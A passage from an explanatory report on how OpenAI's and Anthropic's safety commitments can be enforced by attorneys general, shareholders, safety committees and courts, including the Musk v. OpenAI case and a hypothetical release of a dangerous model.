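The memorandum relies heavily on keeping the attorney general informed and contains no schedule of fines. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general also receives the safety committee's contract, which the public has not seen, and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. With these documents, the attorney general can judge better than any outside critic whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

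It is less certain that an attorney general would act. Both attorneys general are elected, and California's memorandum praises OpenAI for bringing jobs and more than a billion dollars a year to the state. But both had already resisted OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain identified three commitments that OpenAI might be breaking, but neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over them.

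California can also penalise OpenAI under SB 53, a state law on AI safety, if the company breaks its own published Frontier Governance Framework. This enforcement does not depend on the Foundation or shareholders. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework, published in May 2026, is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and largely omits models that OpenAI uses only internally.

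### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had helped found the OpenAI nonprofit and given it money, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He sued in federal court in California in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of his gifts. He also owned a competing AI company, which gave OpenAI grounds to question his motives.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, though she offered an early trial. The trial took place in spring 2026, about half a year after the restructuring was complete, and did not undo it. In September Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that nobody had amended the company's charter since the restructuring.

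The case did make public some evidence that the attorneys general's conditions had not, including Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested and Sutskever's testimony about his memo on Altman. Not For Private Gain's later assessment relied on some of this testimony. The lawsuit, brought by a rival who could afford years of litigation, thus helped outsiders check OpenAI's promises.

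### When directors ignore a warning

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, and its testers report that the model can break into hospital computer systems. A revenue target depends on the release, so the directors vote to go ahead without reading the report.

| Who could act | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The body that appoints directors | The Trust can replace the four directors it elects | The Foundation can replace the whole board |
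| A safety body | The board's safety committee can object, but its power to overrule the board is unconfirmed | The Foundation's committee can halt the release |
| Shareholders | Those with $2 million of stock can sue | Those with 2% of the stock can sue |
| An attorney general | No special agreement is known | California can take the Foundation to court, and Delaware can use its own powers over charities |
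| Hospitals and patients | No claim under the PBC statute | No claim under the PBC statute |

A full trial would come too late. The court ruled on MPower's financing sixteen months after the board approved it, and Moelis took almost three years from the complaint to the Supreme Court's decision. The plaintiffs would need a temporary order, which a judge can issue within days to prevent serious harm that money could not repair.

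At Anthropic, the shareholders would have a good argument, because the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions, and these directors had not read the report. A judge could pause the release until they did, but would be reluctant to decide whether the model was too dangerous. If the directors then read the report, discussed it for an afternoon and voted the same way, the shareholders would have a much weaker case. The court would have delayed the release by perhaps a week, though the trustees could use that time to find new directors.

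The Foundation would have an easier case if OpenAI ignored its committee. Assuming the contract requires approval before a release, the judge would only need to decide whether the committee had given it, not assess the model. An order could then block the release until the committee was satisfied. But the committee would have to refuse first, and the Foundation would have to be willing to sue a company whose board includes most of the Foundation's directors.

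If the Foundation did nothing, the attorney general could ask a court to make it act, provided he knew about the problem. The 21-day notice rule does not cover the release of a model. If a problem arose at a random time, the next quarterly meeting would be about six weeks away on average, and OpenAI would have released the model by then.

A court could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers. If the company had published the model's weights, anyone could have copied them, and no order could recover every copy.
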